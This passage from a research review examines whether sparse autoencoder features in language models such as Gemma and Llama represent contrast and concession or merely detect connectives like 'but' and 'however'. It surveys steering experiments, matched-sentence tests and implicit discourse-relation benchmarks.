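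This is strong evidence that the features don't detect reasoning in general, but the test is strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and only three had to succeed, so a feature that was right in most cases could still fail. Ma and colleagues don't report how features with an undisputed meaning would do on the same test, which would show how often the test rejects good features.

Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. One paraphrase for a feature that responds to plans is a single factual statement that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. It contains no visible reasoning steps, so a reasoning feature should be inactive on it.

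As a small additional check, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidate features, adding each feature's direction at twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on 30 competition math problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Questions | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
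| Mathematics | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Science | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, but that description fits only the third feature. The science questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Steering with feature 1053 probably made the model fail to give usable answers, and strong enough steering in many other directions might do the same. Accuracy never improved, as one would expect if the features aren't reasoning features. But Ma and colleagues say that steering is not a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning, since adding a word like "wait" can by itself improve a model's answers.

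### From reasoning to contrast and concession

These experiments are the best available evidence that a feature with a convincing label can be just a word detector. The same mistake can be made with connectives, because "but" goes with concession at least as regularly as "wait" goes with reconsidering an answer. However, none of the features were selected for contrast or concession. A concession feature would have been a candidate only if it were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text from the Pile, which is full of concessions.

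A feature can fail as a reasoning feature and still track a discourse relation. One of the rejected features in Gemma-3-4B responds to "Then", "Next", "Initially" and "So". Gemini's counterexamples were about painting a room, cleaning a garage and assembling a table. In the first, the speaker primes the walls, waits for the paint to dry and then applies a second coat. There is no problem to solve, but the events follow one another in time, and the words mark that order. A feature for temporal order would be active on all these texts, and so would a feature for the words.

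The paraphrases are some evidence that this feature responds to cue words rather than temporal order, since they drop "Then" and "Next" and the feature is nearly inactive on them. However, they also drop most of the step-by-step narration. One turns a worked answer about multiplication into a general description of multiplication as repeated addition, which has much less temporal order to detect. A proper test would keep the order of events and remove only the connectives, as in "I primed the walls. The paint dried. I applied the second coat."

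Ma and colleagues don't rule out features that respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. Training encourages a model to combine "but" with other signs of a concession, so mixed features would not be surprising for connectives. If the relation is spread over many features, researchers would have to apply the four-case test to groups of features.

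### When a feature misses text like its own examples

A feature that is inactive on "It rained; the streets are dry" may detect only cue words, or it may be an unreliable concession feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such unreliability is. They showed 15 passages that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They chose not to include a description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated one had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too broad.

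In an autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most high-scoring features were active on more than half of the new passages. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages did not explain these failures. People who compared them with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

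Only about 6% of the interpretable features were this unreliable, so a failure on the sentence without "but" would usually mean that the feature depends on the word. That inference needs some caution because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that often became inactive when they cut its examples down to ten tokens on either side. A concession feature may well need an earlier clause outside that window, so the features most relevant here could be among those excluded.

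Sensitivity also depends on the size of the autoencoder, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a more specialised feature can activate in place of a general one, as when an algebra feature replaces a general mathematics feature on algebra. A general concession feature might likewise be inactive whenever a feature for "but" is active, and it would then appear to fail on the easiest of the four cases.

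High sensitivity doesn't distinguish relation features from cue-word features, because GPT-4.1-mini will reuse the connectives from a feature's examples, so a cue-word feature will score well too.

Writing new text to fit a feature's label, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, can expose some wrong labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose label referred to third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

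*SAGE* (2025) describes a more encouraging case, a feature for locks in computer programs, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. The feature was active on the terms "RLock", "mutex" and "synchronized", each from a different programming language, but not on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. It therefore responded to the function rather than to a particular word. Code looks so different from prose that the feature may partly be detecting code. Even so, the example shows that a single feature can pass tests of this kind, so a feature for concession is possible in principle.

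### The test on connectives themselves

No published study appears to have run the four-case test on a feature for "but" or "however". Wang and colleagues came closest, but their rewritten passages covered kinds of reasoning, not contrast or concession. Bhattacharyya and Wein tested concession, but always with a connective present, and they did not examine autoencoder features.

Many studies still judge features mainly by the text that activates them. In *ScopeSAE*, for example, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score each feature from 1 to 5 by how consistent its activating passages were. A feature that detects only the word "but" should score close to 5.

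The layer 12 feature in Gemma-2-2B that promotes "But", "However" and "Nonetheless" would be a good place to start, because it already seems to respond to more than one word. The experiment would need a few hundred sentences about rain, streets and similar topics, in all four combinations, and people would have to check that each edit preserved the intended relation. It would also need a model that can detect the concession in "It rained; the streets are dry". If Gemma-2-2B can't, none of its features can be expected to respond to it.

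## Whether models recognise concession without a connective

"It rained; the streets are dry" contains no connective, so a model that detects only connectives would miss the concession. If a model still represents the dry streets as unexpected, it must have used information about the effects of rain, and so it represents more than the word "but". This could be true even if no single feature represents the concession and every feature labelled as contrast turned out to detect only words.

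### Thirty matched pairs

Mr Brown needs new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. He then heads for an optician. Most readers would start the second sentence with "so" or "therefore". If he heads for a shoe store instead, "however" fits better.

*Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) adapted 30 such pairs from an experiment on human readers. It tested eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read the text on both sides of a gap and predict the missing word. The model had to choose the right kind of connective from a short list of causal ones ("so", "therefore") and concessive ones ("however", "instead", "nevertheless").

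The same models had looked fairly good on newspaper text. Pandia and colleagues hid the connective in 17,476 passages from the Penn corpus and had each model choose among 66 candidates. RoBERTa-large, the best of them, chose the writer's own connective 66% of the time overall and 51% of the time in concessions. The concession figure probably understates how often it recognised the relation, because a model that chose "but" where the writer had "however" got no credit. But the overall figure overstates the model's ability, because BERT and RoBERTa both used "and" as a default. This helped RoBERTa-large reach 79% on conjunctions, but it scored only 34% on results, the relation that goes with "so".

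A default answer doesn't help with matched pairs because it is right for one version and wrong for the other. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Model | Concessive version right | Causal version right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 18 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
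| ALBERT-base | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 17 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

Pandia and colleagues do not report the last column, but it follows from the others:

$$n_{\mathrm{both}} - n_{\mathrm{neither}} = n_{\mathrm{concessive}} + n_{\mathrm{causal}} - 30$$

Seven of the eight models got both versions right in at most 10% of pairs. ALBERT-xxlarge got both right in 30%, while guessing at random on each sentence would give about 25%. ALBERT-base got 27 of the 30 concessive versions right, but it gave the same kind of answer to both versions of every pair, so its answers didn't depend on which shop Mr Brown went to.

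Pandia and colleagues conclude that none of the models could use the context to tell the two relations apart. ALBERT-xxlarge is probably an exception. It changed its answer between the two versions in ten pairs, nine times in the right direction. If the direction were random, nine or more changes would be right about 1% of the time. This was the best result of eight models, so it may be due to chance, but ALBERT-xxlarge probably had some ability to recognise an unmarked concession, and its tendency to give both versions the same answer hid most of it.

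### The same test on newer models

Most language models now read only from left to right, so they can't fill a gap by looking at what follows it. The obvious alternative is to insert each connective and compare the probabilities of the resulting texts. If $x$ is the story up to the gap and $c$ is the ending, the preference for "however" is

$$s(c) = \log P(\text{however}, c \mid x) - \log P(\text{so}, c \mid x)$$

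To get both versions right, $s$ has to be positive for the shoe store and negative for the optician. The text before the gap is the same in both, so the probability of the connective itself cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

$$s(c_{\mathrm{shoe}}) - s(c_{\mathrm{opt}}) = \log\frac{P(c_{\mathrm{shoe}} \mid x, \text{however})}{P(c_{\mathrm{opt}} \mid x, \text{however})} - \log\frac{P(c_{\mathrm{shoe}} \mid x, \text{so})}{P(c_{\mathrm{opt}} \mid x, \text{so})}$$

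The right-hand side measures whether "however" favours the shoe store more than "so" does, and every term in it has a connective in the input. For a left-to-right model, the test therefore mostly measures how well the model uses a connective it has already read, which is what Miao and Kan tested with Bob and the canteen. Llama 3 8B did very well on the similar "so" and "yet" sentences of Bhattacharyya and Wein, so it would probably do much better on the optician pairs than the models of 2021 did. But a better score wouldn't show whether it recognises the concession when Mr Brown heads for the shoe store and there is no connective.

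A better test for these models leaves out the connective and examines what the model writes afterwards, such as its answer to a question about the text. Today's strongest models would probably pass easily. But most of the evidence about individual features comes from much smaller models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and a frontier model's success doesn't show that these smaller models would pass too.

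### Current scores on implicit relations

Most recent results come from a different task, in which a system reads two neighbouring pieces of newspaper text with no connective between them and assigns their relation to one of PDTB's four broad classes. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (Wang and Wu, 2026) compared a range of systems on 1,046 such examples from the second version of the corpus. The first row of the table comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested on the same sections. F1 is an average over the four classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

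| System | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common class | 53.7 | 17.5 |
| ChatGPT, prompted with examples | 50.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Wang and Wu's system | 73.1 | 68.0 |

Wang and Wu's system is a fine-tuned RoBERTa that also learns to produce an explanation for each label. Another language model wrote the explanations for the training examples after seeing the correct labels. Without training on explanations, the system's accuracy was 71.8%, so most of its ability comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

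ChatGPT was less accurate than a system that ignores the text, although its higher F1 shows that it could identify some of the rarer classes. It probably did poorly partly because it hadn't learned where PDTB's annotators draw the boundaries between classes. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which systems built RST trees for whole documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a prompted model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored far below a fine-tuned model with 150 million, and failed to produce a valid tree for nearly half of the documents in one of the two English corpora. DeepSeek is unlikely to understand text less well than the much smaller model, so a prompted model's poor score on a labelling benchmark is weak evidence that it missed the relation.

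A good score can also mislead, because a model may choose the correct label without correctly understanding the passage. Wang and Wu cite *Discursive Socratic Questioning* (2024), by Miao, Liu and colleagues, as evidence that large models' understanding of discourse relations has limited faithfulness.

None of these scores measures concession alone, because the Comparison class also includes contrast. A system could score well on this class by recognising contrasts like Wang and Wu's example of Tokyo stocks falling 1.8% and Hong Kong stocks falling 6.5%, where no expectation is denied.

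### Systems that lose the connective

Another approach is to compare how well the same system does with and without connectives. Gessler and Zeldes did this with encoders, which are language models that read the text on both sides of each word, and decoders, which read from left to right. (These encoders are whole models, unlike the encoder half of a sparse autoencoder.) They fine-tuned both kinds to build RST trees, using the Ettin family, whose encoders and decoders have the same sizes and training data. They then checked whether each clause-sized unit was attached to the right other unit.

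Explicit relations were easier for every system. The encoder led the decoder by about 15 percentage points on both explicit and implicit relations. If the encoder led because it used connectives better, its lead should have been larger on explicit relations. Gessler and Zeldes conclude that its advantage doesn't come from relying on connectives.

This is good evidence about the difference between the two models, but weaker evidence about what either of them represents, since both could depend on connectives to the same extent. A parser could also attach a unit correctly without identifying the relation. For example, it could attach "the streets are dry" to "it rained" without distinguishing a concession from a result.

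Tomisaki and colleagues' Japanese parsers had to name the relation. When "demo" ("but") was removed, the Llama 3 parser lost almost all of its contrast labels for clauses that had contained it. A second parser, built on a version of Llama 3 with additional training on Japanese text, kept only two of its 48 contrast labels for these clauses, and its F1 score on contrast fell from 0.77 to 0.14. The additional training evidently hadn't enabled it to recognise these contrasts from their content.

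Other changes to the input lowered the contrast score less. Hiding the labels of earlier relations lowered it by 0.07 in both Japanese parsers. Hiding the content of earlier clauses lowered it by 0.14 in the first and 0.04 in the second. The parsers therefore used some of the content, but far less than they used "demo".

Tomisaki and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on the Japanese chats without fine-tuning it. Its contrast score was 0.55 with no worked examples and 0.77 with one complete example dialogue, about as good as the fine-tuned parsers. This large gain suggests that much of the initial difficulty was with the labels and the format. However, most of these contrasts contained "demo", and Tomisaki and colleagues did not repeat the deletion with GPT-5.5.

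### When the deletion changes the answer

The Japanese parsers were scored on the assumption that a contrast is still a contrast after "demo" is deleted, but 37 of the 100 English relations that Liu and colleagues tested changed when they deleted the connective. In one of their examples, a savings bank's stock plummeted, and "then" management recommended suspending the dividend. The original label is temporal, but without "then" readers tend to take the recommendation as the reason for the fall. A model that labels the edited text as causal is marked wrong even though its label matches that reading.

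Changed labels can't explain most of the Japanese result. The two parsers dropped about 96% of their contrast predictions, far more than the 37% of labels that changed in the English sample. Deleting "demo" from the start of its clause also leaves the clause grammatical, so the relation is less likely to change. But nobody relabelled the Japanese chats, so the true drop is probably somewhat smaller than reported.

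Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa classified real implicit relations much less accurately when it was trained on explicit relations with their connectives deleted than when it was trained on implicit relations. Explicit relations are useful as training data because they are easy to collect. On the third version of the Penn corpus, however, training on them gave 51.5% accuracy across the four broad classes, compared with 72.4% for training on implicit relations and 43.6% for always choosing the most common class.

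Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the training data. For each example, they compared RoBERTa's internal representation of the text with and without the connective, and dropped the examples where the two were less similar than average for that relation. They also trained the classifier to predict the missing connective before predicting the label. These changes raised accuracy to 57.5%. Changed labels therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. They suspect that differences in grammar and in the mix of relations account for much of the rest.

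If a probe trained on sentences with "but" fails on implicit concessions, the model may have no representation shared by explicit and implicit cases, or some of the probe's training labels may have been wrong for the text it was given.

### Annotators who disagree

Researchers can avoid deleting connectives by using relations that never had one, but the right answer is then often unclear. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that two experts will disagree on about 44% of implicit relations.

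In one of their examples, from a novel, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence describes heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One annotator called the relation a concession, since people don't normally open a window to the rain. Another read to the end of the sentence and decided the two events were just happening at the same time. Both readings are reasonable, and a model that chose either would disagree with one of the annotators.

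The best result that Yung and colleagues cite for the third version of the Penn corpus is 64% accuracy. This is presumably for PDTB's finer classes, because an ordinary RoBERTa classifier in the work of Liu and colleagues already reached 72.4% on the broad classes and 62.6% on the finer ones. It sounds mediocre, but annotator disagreement limits how high any system can score. Suppose that a fraction $p_r$ of experts would give a passage the label $r$. Two experts then agree with probability $A = \sum_r p_r^2$, and the best a system can do is to choose the most popular label, which matches a random expert with probability $\max_r p_r$. For any passage,

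$$A \;\le\; \max_r p_r \;\le\; \sqrt{A}$$

If experts agree 56% of the time on average, the highest possible accuracy is between 56% and about 75%. This range may not apply exactly to this corpus, because its annotators shared a manual and training. Even so, 64% accuracy may be close to the limit rather than a sign that a system only half-understands what it reads.

A system could exceed this limit by learning the habits of particular annotators. Yung and colleagues trained models on DiscoGeM, a collection in which about ten crowd workers labelled each passage. One worker clearly favoured comparisons, and another favoured causal and conditional relations. A model given the identity of the worker behind each label predicted the broad class correctly 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the best model without this information.

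Not all of the disagreement comes from passages with two good readings. When Yung and colleagues examined 300 labels by hand, they attributed 31% to real ambiguity in the text, 11% to mistakes, and 15% to cues that annotators missed or sentences that were hard to follow. A sensible test of concession would keep only passages on which nearly all readers agree, because a model's failures on those can't be blamed on unclear text.

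### Content words as cues

Even a set of implicit concessions with undisputed labels can contain shortcuts, most obviously a stray connective. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the relation is temporal, but the first sentence begins with "Instead", which links it to earlier text. The version of their system without explanations predicted Comparison, possibly because of that word. It made the same error on two sentences about having to "think about" something in advance, perhaps because the phrase appeared in both.

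Opposites such as "cold" and "warm" are another cue. Reig-Alamillo and colleagues measured how common such cues are in the third version of the Penn corpus. They used a dictionary database to build 530 word groups, each with synonyms on one side and their opposites on the other. They then counted how often the two halves of a relation contained words from the same group. For example, in the sentence about gold and utility stocks, "soar" and "thrive" count as synonyms and "inflation" and "disinflation" as opposites.

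About 70% of contrasts and concessions had at least one synonym or opposite match, and synonyms were more common. The matches didn't separate the two relations well. Implicit contrasts and concessions didn't differ significantly in their matches. Explicit concessions had more matches overall than explicit contrasts, though opposites were slightly more frequent in the contrasts. A model that relied on opposites might therefore detect some contrasts, but it would have trouble telling them from concessions.

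Reig-Alamillo and colleagues found significantly fewer word matches in implicit concessions than in explicit ones. They suggest that readers infer implicit concessions from background knowledge, such as that rain makes streets wet, which word matches don't capture. Implicit concessions are therefore a better test of whether a model infers the relation than explicit ones with the connective deleted. However, the study didn't count matches in causal or other relations, so it doesn't show how strongly a match indicates contrast or concession.

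The optician pairs have a similar weakness. "Glasses" goes with "optician", so a model could choose "so" whenever the shop matches the item in the previous sentence and "however" whenever it doesn't. It wouldn't need to know that people usually deal with urgent things first. Changing what the previous sentence says about the glasses removes this shortcut:

| | He heads for the optician | He heads for the shoe store |
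|---|---|---|
| The glasses are more urgent | cause | concession |
| The glasses can wait | concession | cause |

The match between "glasses" and "optician" now occurs with a cause in one row and a concession in the other. Replacing "glasses" with "shoes" in these four versions gives four more, and across all eight no single word or pair of words predicts the relation.

### A result that would settle the question

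These eight versions could be the basis of a test with no connectives at all. Each would end with the same neutral sentence, such as "His wife was surprised", which is more natural after a concession than after a cause. If $\ell_v$ is the log-probability that the model gives this sentence after version $v$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{concession}} \ell_v \;-\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{cause}} \ell_v$$

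A model might predict more surprise after "urgent", after any mention of a shoe store, or when the item and the shop match. If these effects are additive, they change both sums equally and cancel out. The remaining difference depends on combining the item, its urgency and the shop, as a reader must do to notice that Mr Brown has acted unexpectedly.

The test would need a few hundred stories on different topics, with human readers who agree on the relation in nearly every version. It should use a model whose features researchers have already studied, such as Gemma-2-2B. If $\Delta$ were positive in the great majority of stories, the model would have to represent something about the denied expectation, and researchers could then look for where it does so. If $\Delta$ were near zero, but the same model used "however" and "so" correctly in the same stories, then it would need the connective to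 handle the concession, and the label "contrast or concession" would overstate what any of its features represent.

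## Whether changing a feature changes the relation or only the wording

The three views predict different results when someone strengthens a supposed contrast feature after "Bob is hungry". On the word view, the model should write "but" or "however" more often. On the relation view, it should more often contradict what the sentence leads readers to expect, with or without a connective. On the distributed view, strengthening one feature should change little until the intervention is strong enough to damage the text.

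The first two outcomes are hard to tell apart because each tends to produce the other. Even if steering only makes "but" more likely, a model that has written "Bob is hungry, but" will usually continue with a reason he can't eat, such as a closed canteen or an empty wallet. Steering a real concession feature would also produce more connectives, since writers mark most concessions with one.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading this can be. Let $c$ be the share of continuations that contain a contrastive connective, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares that deny an expectation among continuations with and without one. The overall share of concessions is

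$$D = c\,q_1 + (1-c)\,q_0$$

Suppose 80% of continuations with a connective are concessions ($q_1$), compared with 10% of those without one ($q_0$). If steering raises the share of continuations with a connective ($c$) from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall rate of concessions ($D$) rises from 17% to 52%. The feature has tripled the rate of concessions without carrying any information about expectations. A rise in $q_0$ would be much better evidence that the feature changes the relation, but a researcher can see it only by looking separately at the continuations without a connective.

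### Sentence pairs in LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that correspond to 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness and metaphor. For each phenomenon, they wrote five pairs of sentences by hand and edited another 45 from a language model's drafts. One sentence in each pair has the phenomenon, and the other is a minimal edit without it. For the linking verb "be", for example, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

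A feature counts as on in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold. Let $Z_1$ be 1 if the feature is on in the original sentence and 0 if it is off, and let $Z_0$ be the same for the edited sentence. Jing and colleagues computed

$$PS = \Pr[Z_1 = 1 \mid Z_0 = 0] \qquad PN = \Pr[Z_0 = 0 \mid Z_1 = 1]$$

They call $PS$ the probability of sufficiency, which measures how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on. $PN$, the probability of necessity, measures how often removing the phenomenon turns it off. They ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

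$$FRC = \frac{2\,PS\,PN}{PS + PN}$$

Suppose a feature is on in 40 of the 50 original sentences, and the edit turns it off in 36 of those 40. Then $PN$ is 36/40, or 0.9. If the feature is also off in both sentences of nine other pairs, it is off in 45 edited sentences. Then $PS$ is 36/45, or 0.8, and the harmonic mean is about 0.85. The features that Jing and colleagues selected for English pragmatic phenomena, which include discourse markers, averaged 0.79.

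Jing and colleagues required each edit to delete or replace the trigger while preserving the meaning. This works well for the past tense, because the verb form is the phenomenon, but badly for discourse relations. For "It rained, but the streets are dry", the obvious edit is "It rained; the streets are dry", which is still a concession. A feature for the word "but" is on in every original and off in every edit, so it gets a perfect score. A feature that tracked concession perfectly would be on in both sentences of every pair, so its $PN$ would be zero and it would never reach the top of the ranking.

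An editor could instead remove the concession itself, as in "It rained, so the streets are wet", but that would change the claim about the streets. Even then, a feature for "but" would score just as well as a feature for concession.

Another of their tests has the same gap. A feature for adversativity (contrast and concession) was active on 76 of 80 adversative sentences and on none of the 320 sentences that expressed sequence, cause, parallel statements or conditions. The feature is selective, but those other relations normally go with different connectives, so a detector for "but" and its synonyms would produce the same numbers. The test includes no adversative sentences without a connective and no sentences that use "but" for something else.

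To see where in the model different features matter, Jing and colleagues ran 50 English sentences through it and recorded which known features were most active at each layer. Discourse markers were among the ten leading phenomena in layers 9 to 16, along with tag questions, turn-taking and politeness. This fits well with Bhattacharyya and Wein's results for Llama 3 8B, where they could best predict the outcome of "so" and "yet" sentences from attention heads in layers 8 to 16. However, Jing and colleagues define discourse markers as words that organise or signal the flow of discourse, so the features they found are for a class of words. The model could still compute relations in these layers, but this result doesn't measure them.

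### Steering causality

Jing and colleagues also changed features while the model was writing. They set a feature's activation to 10 to strengthen it and to 0 to remove it, and had GPT-4o compare the result with the model's unsteered text. A trial succeeded if the phenomenon became more prominent after strengthening, or less prominent after removal. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

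| Phenomenon | Strengthened | Random feature strengthened | Removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Of the features tested, those for causality are closest to contrast and concession, and their results are weak. In 50 trials per condition, strengthening the causality features succeeded 16 times, compared with 10 for random features, and removing them succeeded 20 times, compared with 18. If the causality features were no better than random ones, a gap of six or more in either direction would occur about one time in five. Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested have clear causal effects, which seems too strong for causality.

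Even a large effect would have been ambiguous, because a model that merely wrote "therefore" more often could have counted as a success. GPT-4o's instructions defined the prominence of causality partly by "the frequency and precision of causal connectives", with "because", "therefore" and "thus" as examples, though they also mentioned the depth of the reasoning.

Two of the sample outputs show a form appearing without its function. Strengthening a past-tense feature in layer 8 made the model produce broken text such as "I having me had", with many more past-tense verbs but no story. Jing and colleagues also report that strengthening a simile feature made the model use a simile when asked for a sentence about winter. The output begins "As the cold descends". "As" introduces many similes, but here it means "while", and the sentence doesn't compare the cold to anything. This is one example,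 and the steered text is figurative in other ways (it ends with "an icy haze"). But the same kind of mistake would matter for connectives, because a text can contain "however" without denying anything.

Removing a feature generally had less effect than strengthening it. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features control the same phenomenon, so others compensate when one is missing, as the distributed view predicts. Their test of this was inconclusive. When they changed up to four simile or politeness features at once, strengthening succeeded less often and removal more often, but the same happened with random features. This is probably because larger changes damage the text, which makes any phenomenon less likely to appear in it.

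### Features chosen from words like "however"

When models write out their reasoning, researchers can also measure whether the answer is right. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in layer 19 of the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B that Ma and colleagues also studied. They first compared how often words occurred in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. After dropping words that are common in books, they chose ten that seemed to mark reasoning. Their examples of reasoning words include "perhaps" for uncertainty, "alternatively" for exploration and "however" for reflection.

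They then gave every feature a ReasonScore. Let $\mu_i^R$ be feature $i$'s average activation near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and let $\mu_i^O$ be its average activation everywhere else. The score is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^R}{\sum_j \mu_j^R}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^O}{\sum_j \mu_j^O}$$

Dividing by the sums turns each average into a share of all features' activity. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is divided among the ten words. It is 1 if the activity is equal near all ten and 0 if the feature is active near only one. For a feature that is equally active near two of the words and inactive near the rest, $H_i$ is about 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value.

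This penalty removes detectors for a single word, but not for the whole class. It also works against contrast features, because a feature that responded to "however" but not "perhaps" would lose most of its score, whether it tracked the word or the concession. The features that remain probably track hesitation or changes of direction in general, and they are only indirect evidence about contrast.

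Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46. They tested the effect of strengthening each of the 46 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, by adding the feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. Nine features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight reduced it by two to four points. They tested the best nine, and one that shortened the text, on two further benchmarks. The table shows four of these ten features, giving the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers and the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens.

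| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12.4 | 93.2%, 3.9 | 50.0%, 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7%, 12.0 | 95.0%, 3.6 | 53.0%, 7.5 |
| 25953 | 60.0%, 12.8 | 94.2%, 4.2 | 53.0%, 8.1 |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14.1 | 94.0%, 4.7 | 51.0%, 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11.1 | 93.0%, 3.4 | 46.5%, 6.7 |

The gains are real but less impressive than they look as percentages. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so feature 61104 raised the model's correct answers from 16 to 20, and a gain of 3.4 points is a single problem. The gains on MATH-500 are partly due to selection, because Galichin and colleagues chose nine of the features because they did well on that benchmark. Ma and colleagues saw no improvement when they steered a different model at the same relative strength.

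Steering most of the features also made the reasoning longer. In one example, a model asked to convert a point to polar coordinates wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning without steering and about 2,000 with it. The steered reasoning ended with a list of the checks the model had done. Galichin and colleagues take such results as evidence that the features are responsible for reasoning.

Strengthening a feature that represents doubt about the previous step should produce longer text with more reconsidering. So should strengthening a feature that only makes "however" or "alternatively" more likely, since a model trained on long reasoning will usually follow "alternatively" with another method. The researchers' ablation tests suggest that the ten words themselves play a functional role in the model's reasoning. If so, more of these words could produce both the extra checks and the better answers.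 To separate the explanations, one could strengthen the feature while preventing the model from writing any of the ten words. If the model still went back and checked its work, the feature would be doing more than adding words.

Neither explanation easily accounts for feature 61104. Galichin and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty, yet changing it gave the largest gain on AIME and slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks. Its effect evidently doesn't depend on making the model write more.

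Their best evidence against simple word detection comes from comparing models. A detector for "however" should exist before a model learns to write long reasoning, because the word is common in ordinary text. But when they trained an autoencoder on the original Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 46 features had a close match. When they trained it further on reasoning text, still with the original model, only 4% had matches. When they trained it on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, between 51% and 60% did. The features seem to depend on something the model acquired during reasoning training. That could be a representation of doubt, or just a stronger tendency to write "wait" and "however" at certain points. Reasoning training could also have rotated an existing word feature far enough to fall below the similarity threshold.

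### Comparison with prompting and simpler methods

Asking a model to write more contrasts is easier than changing a feature. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and Arora (2025), compares sparse autoencoders with prompting and other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the target concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

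The current leaderboard is on Stanford NLP's *AxBench* page. The last column of the table averages the two settings for the larger model, since the filtered features have scores only for that model.

| Method | All four settings | Gemma-2-9B only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.07 |
| Direction trained for the task (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.52 |
| Autoencoder features, filtered | – | 0.51 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.24 |
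| Autoencoder features | 0.165 | 0.17 |

Difference in means is about the simplest steering method. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers along the result. It beats ordinary autoencoder features, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from steering a single feature.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) filters features using an input score and an output score, and the filtered features steer about three times as well as the unfiltered ones. The input score is high if the feature is active on the tokens it promotes. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes those tokens more prominent in the model's output. Features with high output scores steer much better than features with high input scores, which are relatively ineffective even when they look relevant. Many of the dashboard features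 for "but" and "however" are active on the words they promote, so they may be poor choices for steering.

For contrast, though, filtering features by output score makes it harder to tell whether a feature changes the relation or only the wording. A feature that promotes "However" scores high because it makes the model write "However", so the filter favours features that control wording. A relation feature that changed the content of the next clause without promoting particular words might not pass.

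Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original benchmark was unfair to autoencoders because the features were badly labelled. They relabelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching their activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the results came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but stayed below those of prompting. They also found texts that matched the target topic but got a concept rating of zero from the judge.

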